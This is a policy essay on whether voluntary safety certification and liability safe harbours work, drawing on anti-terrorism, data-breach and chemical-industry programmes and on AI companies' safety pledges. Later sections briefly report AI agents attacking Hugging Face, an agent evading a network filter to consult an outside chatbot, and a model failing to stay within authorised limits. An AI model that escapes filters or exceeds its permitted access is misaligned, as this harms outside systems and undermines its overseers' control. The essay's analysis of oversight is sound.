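After the September 2001 attacks, companies that sold security products feared that survivors of the next attack would sue them for more than they were worth. Congress responded in 2002 with the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act, or SAFETY Act. A seller can ask the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to approve a product or service at one of two levels. The lower level, designation, caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance DHS requires it to carry and rules out punitive damages. The higher level, certification, adds a defence that Petrone Risk's *SAFETY Act* describes as immunity from claims arising from acts of terrorism. The law covers sales to private customers as well as to governments, as FindLaw's *SAFETY Act Provides Sweeping Liability Limitations for Qualified Anti-Terrorism Products and Services*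 explains.

Companies did apply, and DHS had made 240 awards by the end of 2008, according to FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009). Certifications rose from 3 in 2004 to 42 in 2006, then fell to 24 in 2008. DHS has since approved its 1,000th technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OKs 1,000th Anti-Terrorism Product Under SAFETY Act*. Many of these technologies are services. For example, DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists a company whose unarmed officers screen people at airports, approved from March 2020 to April 2025.

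This shows that companies will submit to an outside review to get protection from lawsuits, even when nobody makes them, but not that the review made anyone safer. Congress mainly wanted more anti-terrorism products on the market, so the right measure of success would be the number of useful products that companies would not have sold without the protection. According to ExecutiveGov, the department's criteria include whether the seller could deploy the technology without the protection. By contrast, the 2025 versions of SB 813 would have protected any certified developer, including one like Developer A that would have taken nearly the same care anyway.

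The SAFETY Act's protection applies only to claims arising from terrorism, so courts have had few chances to test it. The best-known attempt to use it followed the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas music festival, where a gunman firing from a hotel killed 60 people. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel, asked federal courts to rule that the Act barred the survivors' claims because the festival's security contractor had a certificate. MGM settled in 2019 for up to $800 million, before any court had ruled on the argument.

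Ball's safe harbour and the SAFETY Act both excuse a company for harm that a criminal chose to do. But under the SAFETY Act, a government department is the certifier, so sellers aren't tempted to shop for a lenient one, and sellers must carry insurance, so victims have some money to claim. The Act also protects products meant to stop criminals, whereas a criminal may use an AI model to do the harm.

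### Ohio's defence for hacked companies

Since November 2018, the Ohio Data Protection Act has given businesses an affirmative defence when they are sued for negligence over a data breach. *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, a legal analysis of the Act, explains that a business must prove it had a cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to one of ten recognised frameworks. The programme must be written and must protect personal information against anticipated threats, according to Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*. A business without such a programme does not violate the Act. Goering Center's *Ohio’s new data protection act* (2019) calls compliance "completely voluntary", and Burgess (2018), in *Ohio’s Data Protection Act*, contrasts the Act with the punitive approach of privacy laws in California and Colorado.

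The Ohio law has no certifier, so a business decides for itself whether it conforms and proves this only if someone sues. This avoids the cost of an audit and the problem of lenient auditors, but the business can't be sure of its protection until a court has reviewed its programme. The March 2025 text of SB 813 offered developers that certainty, since producing a certificate would have been enough to secure the protection.

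The defence also does not apply to claims for breach of contract or of a statute. For this reason, *Ohio Enacts Unique Safe Harbor to Reduce Data Breach Litigation Risks* warns that it may have limited value. If the shop had promised in its terms of sale to keep Ana's details secure, she could sue for breach of that promise instead.

Several states have copied the idea in part. Utah and Iowa adopted similar defences. Connecticut removed only punitive damages, and Texas did the same in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

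It is hard to say how many businesses have responded or whether hackers now steal less. Businesses don't apply for the defence, so Ohio has no list of users like the one DHS keeps. The legal analyses from 2018 and 2019 explain the incentive but came too early to measure its effect. Reported breaches would be a poor measure, because a company that improves its security may detect intrusions it used to miss. The spread of these laws shows that legislators like the bargain, but it is only weak evidence that the bargain works.

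Under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, a factory certified as clean can effectively delay inspections and fines, according to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). The economist Allen Blackman and his colleagues found in 2010 that the threat of fines persuaded factories to join. But factories that had completed the programme were not fined at a much lower rate than others, so any lasting improvement was probably small.

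### Telling the programme from the company

Improvement among a programme's members doesn't show that the programme worked, because they might have improved without it. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* relies on such improvement when it credits a chemical industry programme with lower emissions and fewer injuries in 2023.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that members of a programme each emitted 100 tonnes of a chemical before joining and 80 tonnes afterwards, while non-members went from 60 tonnes to 48. Both groups cut their emissions by 20%, which suggests that something other than the programme, such as cheaper equipment, caused the fall. The programme could still truthfully announce its members' 20% cut, and critics could truthfully reply that members emit more than non-members, but neither fact measures the programme's effect.

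Comparing changes in this way accounts for permanent differences between companies. It works less well when a company joins because it has already ordered cleaner equipment, since that company will then improve faster than others for reasons unrelated to the programme. STAP's *Environmental Certification and the GEF* (2020), advice from the scientific panel of an international environmental fund, warns that companies with good practices are more likely to join voluntary programmes, and that people who design certification projects typically ignore this.

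Researchers have two main remedies. One is to match each member with a non-member of similar size, industry and past emissions. This works only if they can observe whatever made the member join, and they usually can't see a company's order book. The better remedy is to find something that pushed some companies to join but had no other effect on their emissions. Economists call this an instrumental variable.

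Suppose a government writes to a random half of a group of companies, inviting them to join a voluntary emissions programme. Of those invited, 60% join, compared with 30% of the rest. A year later, the invited companies emit 3 tonnes less on average than the others. The letters caused an extra 30% of the invited companies to join. If the letters had no other effect, joining must have cut those companies' emissions by an average of 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 tonnes. Because the calculation compares invited companies with uninvited ones, it isn't biased by differences between companies that choose to join and those that don't. It would be wrong, however, if the letters also changed emissions in another way, for instance by frightening companies that stayed out into cutting theirs.

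*The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* identifies only 37 relevant studies of certificates for environmentally friendly goods and services, of which 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Six of those 14 found a benefit.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, though a board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes required members to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Members graded their own progress.

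King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. Since 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to any programme. King and Lenox used the reports up to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business. They classed a facility as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

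Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, understandably, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But heavy polluters were also more likely to join. After joining, members improved relative to their industry more slowly than non-members did.

The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. When King and Lenox controlled for all permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, since membership grew from 130 companies to 160. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to claim that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it didn't make members improve faster.

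The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began cutting theirs faster after Responsible Care started, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, it put pressure on those that stayed out, as supporters of voluntary AI standards hope their standards will, and a comparison of members with non-members would not show this benefit. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which could explain the change just as well.

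King and Lenox also warn that, after an accident, a company could cite its membership in a voluntary programme as proof that it had followed accepted practice and was not negligent. Heavily polluting companies gain the most from this protection. The audit clause in California's SB 813 gives AI developers a similar opportunity.

### Fewer accidents and more pollution

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, appears to have reduced accidents at American plants. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used data on nearly 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their instrument for membership was the pressure companies faced from regulators over pollution, which made them more likely to join but, they assumed, had no direct effect on accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants,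 a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

The assumption behind the larger figure is doubtful, because a company in trouble over pollution may tighten its safety procedures at the same time. Even the smaller figure would mean valuable savings, which the two economists put at $180 million a year.

The same two researchers also studied pollution in the industry over the same years. They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. The programme appears to have prevented accidents but increased pollution.

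This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. By sharing good practice, a voluntary programme can help companies avoid losses they already fear, but it gives them little reason to prevent losses that other people bear. If so, an AI programme should do best at preventing the theft of model weights, because developers already want to prevent it. It should do much less to protect someone like Ana, whose losses the developer hardly notices.

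From 2005 the association made outside audits compulsory for members. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect. These results don't rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. But they give reason to doubt that audits alone can make a weakly enforced programme effective.

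### Did 33/50 cut toxic emissions?

In 1991 the EPA wrote to the heads of thousands of companies and asked them to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. Vidovic and Khanna note that companies faced no penalty for declining to join the 33/50 programme or for dropping out later, and that it offered them little except certificates, publicity and advice.

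The country reached both targets a year early, but this overstates what the programme achieved, because companies had begun cutting releases before it existed. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, releases had fallen by 33% by 1991, the year the first letters went out, and any reduction since 1988 counted towards the targets whatever its cause. Two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, so companies had to phase them out under an international treaty.

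Economists have argued for two decades about the remaining reductions. The first major study, by Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon in 1999, found that participants cut emissions more than non-participants. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports a reply from Vidovic and Khanna, who argued that the effect disappears once the analysis accounts for changes over time that affected all companies.

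A company counted as a participant even if only one of its factories had made a commitment. For a more precise comparison, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) took 2,034 factories belonging to 197 participating companies and compared those that had made their own commitment with those that hadn't. Emissions fell over the period, but committing was not associated with the fall. Since both groups had parents in the programme, differences between companies that join and companies that don't can't explain the result. But if head offices had told all their factories to cut emissions, the comparison would not show that effect. A rival study that also included factories of non-participating companies did find a reduction associated with the programme.

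*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) examines about 12,000 factories. The researchers used as their instrument the EPA's invitations to the first 600 companies, which resemble the invitation letters in the invented example. The EPA chose those companies for their high emissions rather than at random, so the researchers also controlled for each company's emissions in 1990. Factories of participating companies were 9% to 35% more likely to adopt each of several methods of reducing pollution. The programme had its strongest effect on waste treatment, which destroys or stabilises a chemical after the factory has produced it, although the EPA would have preferred factories to produce less of it. AI developers could respond similarly, by adding a filter to a dangerous model instead of training a safer one.

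EPA (2016) calls the evidence on federal voluntary programmes mixed. I think the 33/50 programme most likely caused real but modest changes in factories, much smaller than the national figures implied.

### ISO 14001 and the pooled results

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it sets no limit on emissions, but outside auditors have always been able to certify that a site meets it, which was not the case in the early years of Responsible Care.

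*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, an evaluation covering thousands of American manufacturing sites, finds that the ISO 14001 standard attracted sites that were already cleaner than average and that these sites then improved further. In 2005, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash similarly found, using data on over 3,000 sites, that certified sites reduced their emissions faster than the rest, even though ISO 14001 does not strongly punish members that slack off.

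This seems to contradict the finding that audits added nothing to Responsible Care. Both findings can hold if audits work largely by deciding who joins. A company that expects to fail an audit won't apply for ISO 14001. When the chemical association introduced audits in 2005, it had already admitted its members, and dirty companies that had joined to protect their reputations had an incentive to do just enough to stay. On this view, a certifier needs to be strict from the start, because becoming strict later will be difficult.

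Reviews that pool many studies reach similar conclusions. In 2008 Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined earlier results on voluntary environmental programmes and found no evidence that participants improved more than non-participants overall. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024) draws on 103 studies of 23 programmes and finds that participants do better in programmes with more rigorous internal rules. This may be partly because rigorous programmes attract companies that would have improved anyway. Pooling the studies doesn't remove that bias, which many of them share.

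### Which conditions hold for AI

The nuclear industry's programme is the usual example of success. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and its inspectors visit members' plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the programme highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and a federal regulator backed the programme. INPO twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

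Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure groups or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially, and have a way to revise their rules. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

A voluntary AI scheme can include outside audits, though auditors still depend on developers for access. If audits help mainly by discouraging bad companies from applying, the reward has to depend on the result. SB 813 rewards a developer for being audited, even if it fails, so it does little to deter careless developers.

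In 2003 Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes and found that those that could credibly threaten to expel members were better at avoiding an influx of heavily polluting companies. At the time of King and Lenox's study, Responsible Care had never expelled a member for breaking its codes. An AI certifier could withdraw a certificate, but this would harm a developer only if the certificate was valuable to it. Under the enacted SB 813, a developer that loses its auditor's approval loses one piece of favourable evidence.

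INPO could call on an agency with the power to close a nuclear plant. California has proposed a power to shut down AI models but hasn't enacted it. A certifier that discovered a serious danger could tell the public or the Attorney General, but enforcement would depend on whether an existing law applied.

Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations write environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe. Frontier AI now fits that description, and few companies are involved. But Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when the whole industry suffers for one company's failure, each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. Nuclear utilities could resist this temptation fairly easily because they weren't competing with each other for customers. AI developers do compete,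 and one that delays a model for safety may lose business to another that doesn't.

**AI falls furthest short on results that outsiders can measure.** Responsible Care's disappointing results came to light only because a separate law made every chemical plant report its emissions. King and Lenox chose to measure emissions instead of accidents because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company's performance. AI catastrophes would be even rarer.

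A hypothetical example shows how little we might learn. Ten developers each have a 1% yearly risk of causing a disaster. Five of them join a certification scheme that cuts their risk to 0.4%, an excellent result. After ten years, there is about a 50% chance that neither group has had a disaster, so the figures would show no benefit. There is an 11% chance that only the certified group has had one, and the scheme would then seem to have made things worse. There is about a one-in-three chance that only the uncertified group has had one, which would clearly favour certification.

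Regulators would therefore have to judge an AI scheme by more frequent events, such as minor escapes from test environments, successful frauds or safeguards defeated by users. These are worth counting, but Responsible Care shows the risk of relying on any one of them. Anyone who judged that programme by its members' pollution would have concluded that it was failing when it was probably preventing accidents. An AI scheme could instead appear to succeed, with fewer embarrassing chatbot replies every year, while the risk of a catastrophe stayed the same.

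A state could learn more if it planned the evaluation before the scheme began. It might offer free audits to a random selection of the many businesses that build products on other companies' models, then compare incidents among all those invited with incidents among the rest. It would have to require both groups to report incidents, since volunteers may report selectively. It would learn little about frontier developers this way, because there are too few of them for such a comparison.

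## How well AI companies have kept voluntary commitments

AI companies have made public promises about safety since 2023, well before any state offered to recognise a certifier. Most of these promises had no auditor and carried no legal reward or penalty, so a company that broke one risked little except its reputation. The companies' record is the most direct evidence of what frontier developers do when nobody can force them to keep their promises.

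### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to let outsiders do the same. They also promised to protect model weights from theft, pay people who reported weaknesses, and publish what their models could and could not do.

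In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple came last with 4. Scores on individual commitments varied even more.

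| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Empower the teams responsible for trust and safety | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

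Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped them sell their products. For example, every company described its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway. Watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92%, but half the companies earned those points without effort because they made no models that produce sound or pictures. Without the four questions on watermarking, the overall average would fall below 50%.

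The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, and eleven companies scored zero on it. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the scores of individual companies fit the lower figure. The average for paying outsiders to report weaknesses was also low, at 34%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight was about publishing information, and a company may guard its weights carefully without publishing how it does so. This explanation is less convincing for rewards to outsiders who report weaknesses, because a company that wants those reports has good reason to advertise the rewards. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child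 abuse.

It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. Responsible Care raised the same difficulty, but the chemical industry had to report its emissions. The White House created no way to monitor its commitments, so nobody has comparable figures from before and after AI companies signed.

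### Grades for 2026

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' safety practices in general. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Change since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Same |
| OpenAI | C | Down |
| Google DeepMind | C | Same |
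| Meta | D+ | Up |
| Z.ai | D− | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Same |
| xAI | F | Down |
| DeepSeek | F | Down |
| Mistral | F | Not graded before |

The companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers their plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other companies failed. The new edition added indicators for military use and the handling of serious incidents, so some overall grades may have fallen because the test changed.

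The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and some of its indicators reflect this, such as credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. Mistral told AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, which it releases for anyone to download and modify. The objection is fair for some indicators, since a company can't monitor people who run its model on their own computers, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a full safety framework.

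The index's finding on pledges to pause depends much less on how anyone weighs the indicators. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Although they promised less restraint, the same four companies had also published fuller safety frameworks that disclosed more about their safety plans.

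### How safety frameworks became law

A safety framework is a document in which a company explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Later that month, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish frameworks defining intolerable levels of risk. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs around the deadline, and xAI published a draft.

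Other signatories kept the promise less well. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both signed in Seoul, but two years later the Future of Life Institute was still urging each of them to publish a full framework. Neither company appears to have suffered much for this. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments and had no published framework.

California then made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The framework must describe how the developer has incorporated national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The act also protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General's office seek civil penalties.

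More importantly, the act requires these developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Ignoring a framework, which risked embarrassment in 2024, can now bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The duty applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, whether or not they ever signed a voluntary commitment.

This is the best example in AI of a voluntary practice becoming law, but the order of events alone doesn't show that the practice caused the law. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required the largest developers to write safety plans. Its author introduced it in February of that year, before the Seoul summit and before most companies had a framework, so California's legislators already wanted such a requirement. Some companies may have published frameworks because they expected a law and hoped to shape it.

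Voluntary frameworks probably influenced the content of California's SB 53 more than they influenced whether it passed. In the act's findings, the Legislature noted that major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The act legally requires each company to follow its own framework, an approach the Legislature could hardly have chosen if no such frameworks existed. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, which was easier for a company that already had a framework than for one that would have had to create one.

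The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. So we can't credit voluntary effort with all of the recent improvement. Even these fuller frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who could stop a release.

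SB 53 also keeps a weakness of the voluntary system, because developers still write most of the rules they must follow. A developer can revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification, so it can stay in compliance by replacing an inconvenient promise with an easier one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made the best-known promise of restraint, which was to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

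Anthropic cited competition as its reason. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would be less able to do safety research. Anthropic said this could make the world less safe.

Whether this is right depends on how much a pause helps rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's next model has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster if released now and a 0.2% chance after six months of extra safety work, while a less careful rival's model has a 1% chance. If the pause sends customers and investors to the rival, letting it hurry and raising its risk to 1.4%, the combined risk rises from about 1.5% to about 1.6%. If the rival's risk rises only to 1.1%, the combined risk falls to about 1.3%.

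Nobody knows these figures, and the company deciding whether to pause stands to lose money if it does. The new condition also removes the pledge when it matters most, because the temptation to release a model too early is strongest in a close race. A developer far ahead of its rivals can wait even without a pledge. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained of a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic restore the pledge.

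Anthropic's new policy also committed the company to publishing risk reports. METR publicly criticized one in May, which shows that the reports give outsiders something specific to dispute. But a company gives up much less by disclosing a risk than by stopping work because of it.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the index's introduction, they attached the condition that leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. The proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

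Even a purely American agreement could face legal challenges under competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree to. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. So a company that will pause only if its rivals agree to pause may find it hard to reach that agreement lawfully without a government's help.

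### The pauses companies did make

A few months after Anthropic changed its policy, it and OpenAI both voluntarily paused some work. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

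In September, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had evaded a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

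These decisions count in the companies' favour, because no law required them and even a few weeks' delay can be expensive in a fast-moving industry. They show that AI companies will sometimes stop voluntarily, despite the abandoned pledges.

But the companies also had selfish reasons to stop. Another escape could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws, and a developer that can't control its agents may damage its own systems. The pauses came after incidents that had already harmed or alarmed other people. A promise to pause at a threshold is supposed to take effect after a company sees a warning sign but before anything goes wrong.

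The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and in August it paused some of its work. Its published pledges were therefore a poor guide to what it would do, and outsiders can't plan on a company showing good judgement of this kind.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

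Each company agreed to four layers of control.

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The text, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces it, includes ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
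2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might make sense at some point, but they did not ask for that immediately.

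Whether a company signs an accord like this one is a poor guide to how careful it is. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and were among the six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues. xAI did sign the accord, less than three months after it received a failing grade for its safety practices.

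Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and open to public verification. The accord does better than the 2023 commitments on the first two. Whether a company has hired an outside auditor is a factual question, but people could disagree about whether its internal controls are "robust". The accord's measures suit developers that train frontier models, while the 2023 commitments asked some companies to protect the weights of models that they mostly had not built.

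The accord does badly on public verification. Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and nothing in the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they may later fill some of these gaps.

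The administration met the signatories again on 3 December and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then too. The 2023 commitments had no timetable like this.

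In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. On the available terms, "binding" seems too strong. xAI will be the most interesting case because in July the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. If xAI has a working team and an outside auditor by January, the accord will have achieved something that reputational pressure alone had not.

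Soon afterward, in early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten that grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland. Developers promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse says it is unclear how binding the principles are. It will also be hard to judge whether developers have kept them, since almost any developer could claim that its model was honest by design.

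Governments are not well prepared to check whether companies keep these commitments. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, report an assessment of 24 countries in which most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in verification and accountability. They call for countries to coordinate so that others can check, compare and track safety commitments.

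### What a certificate would add to a promise

Unlike these voluntary commitments, certification adds an outside check and, in the stronger proposals, a legal reward. Companies' failures to keep their commitments therefore don't prove that voluntary certification would fail.

The outside check would help most where companies have good reasons for secrecy. A developer that won't tell the public how it protects its model weights could show a certifier its safeguards in confidence. Some of the scores of zero in the 2025 study would probably become passes, and others would prove to be real failures. The check would also make it harder for a company to satisfy a vague promise with a partnership or a blog post.

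A certifier could also hold a developer to a rule that the developer could not rewrite. Anthropic could drop its pledge because it had written the pledge itself. If a certifier's standard had included the same requirement, Anthropic would have had to persuade the certifier to change it or give up the certificate.

But Anthropic could have given up the certificate. For a company with so much revenue, legal protection would have to be worth an enormous amount to outweigh the fear of falling behind in a close race. A voluntary certifier that required companies to pause even if their competitors didn't might therefore lose its most important clients when it told them to pause.

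Liability protection could matter more for companies that care little about their reputation for safety. Four companies did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, though it would have taken little more than some staff time. xAI already faces injury suits in American courts, so it might accept an audit in exchange for protection from liability, even though bad grades did not persuade it to. The offer would be a weaker incentive for a foreign company with few assets that an American court could reach.

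The enacted SB 813 offers very little liability protection, and may offer it for something companies were going to do anyway. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's deadline for hiring external auditors. If those auditors work to a standard identified under the act, the accord's six signatories could cite in court the audits they had already promised the president.

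## Ways to attach a cost to staying out

If a certificate is worth too little to attract a careless developer, a government can make it expensive to go without one. Developer B, the hypothetical company that could cause a $50 billion disaster but has only $3 billion in assets, would lose $16.8 million a year by joining a scheme with a safe harbour, so it would join if staying out cost more than that. Even a law that hasn't passed yet could create this cost if Developer B expects it to pass.

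### Volunteering to avoid a law

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this kind of threat in 1998. A regulator offers a polluter an agreement to cut its pollution. If they can't agree, there is a probability p that the legislature will impose a cut by law. A company that cares only about money accepts the agreement if

C_V ≤ p × C_M

C_V is the cost of keeping the agreement and C_M is the cost of obeying the law. An agreement can cost less than a law that achieves the same cut, because the company chooses its own methods, so both sides may gain by avoiding the law.

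Suppose a compulsory rule would cost Developer B $40 million a year, and joining the voluntary scheme would prevent it. Developer B would join if it thought the rule otherwise had more than a 42% chance of passing. But this also limits how costly the scheme can be. If the chance were 50%, Developer B would refuse any scheme that cost it more than $20 million a year. Segerson and Miceli conclude that voluntary agreements can be good or bad for the environment, depending partly on how strong the threat of regulation is and who has more bargaining power.

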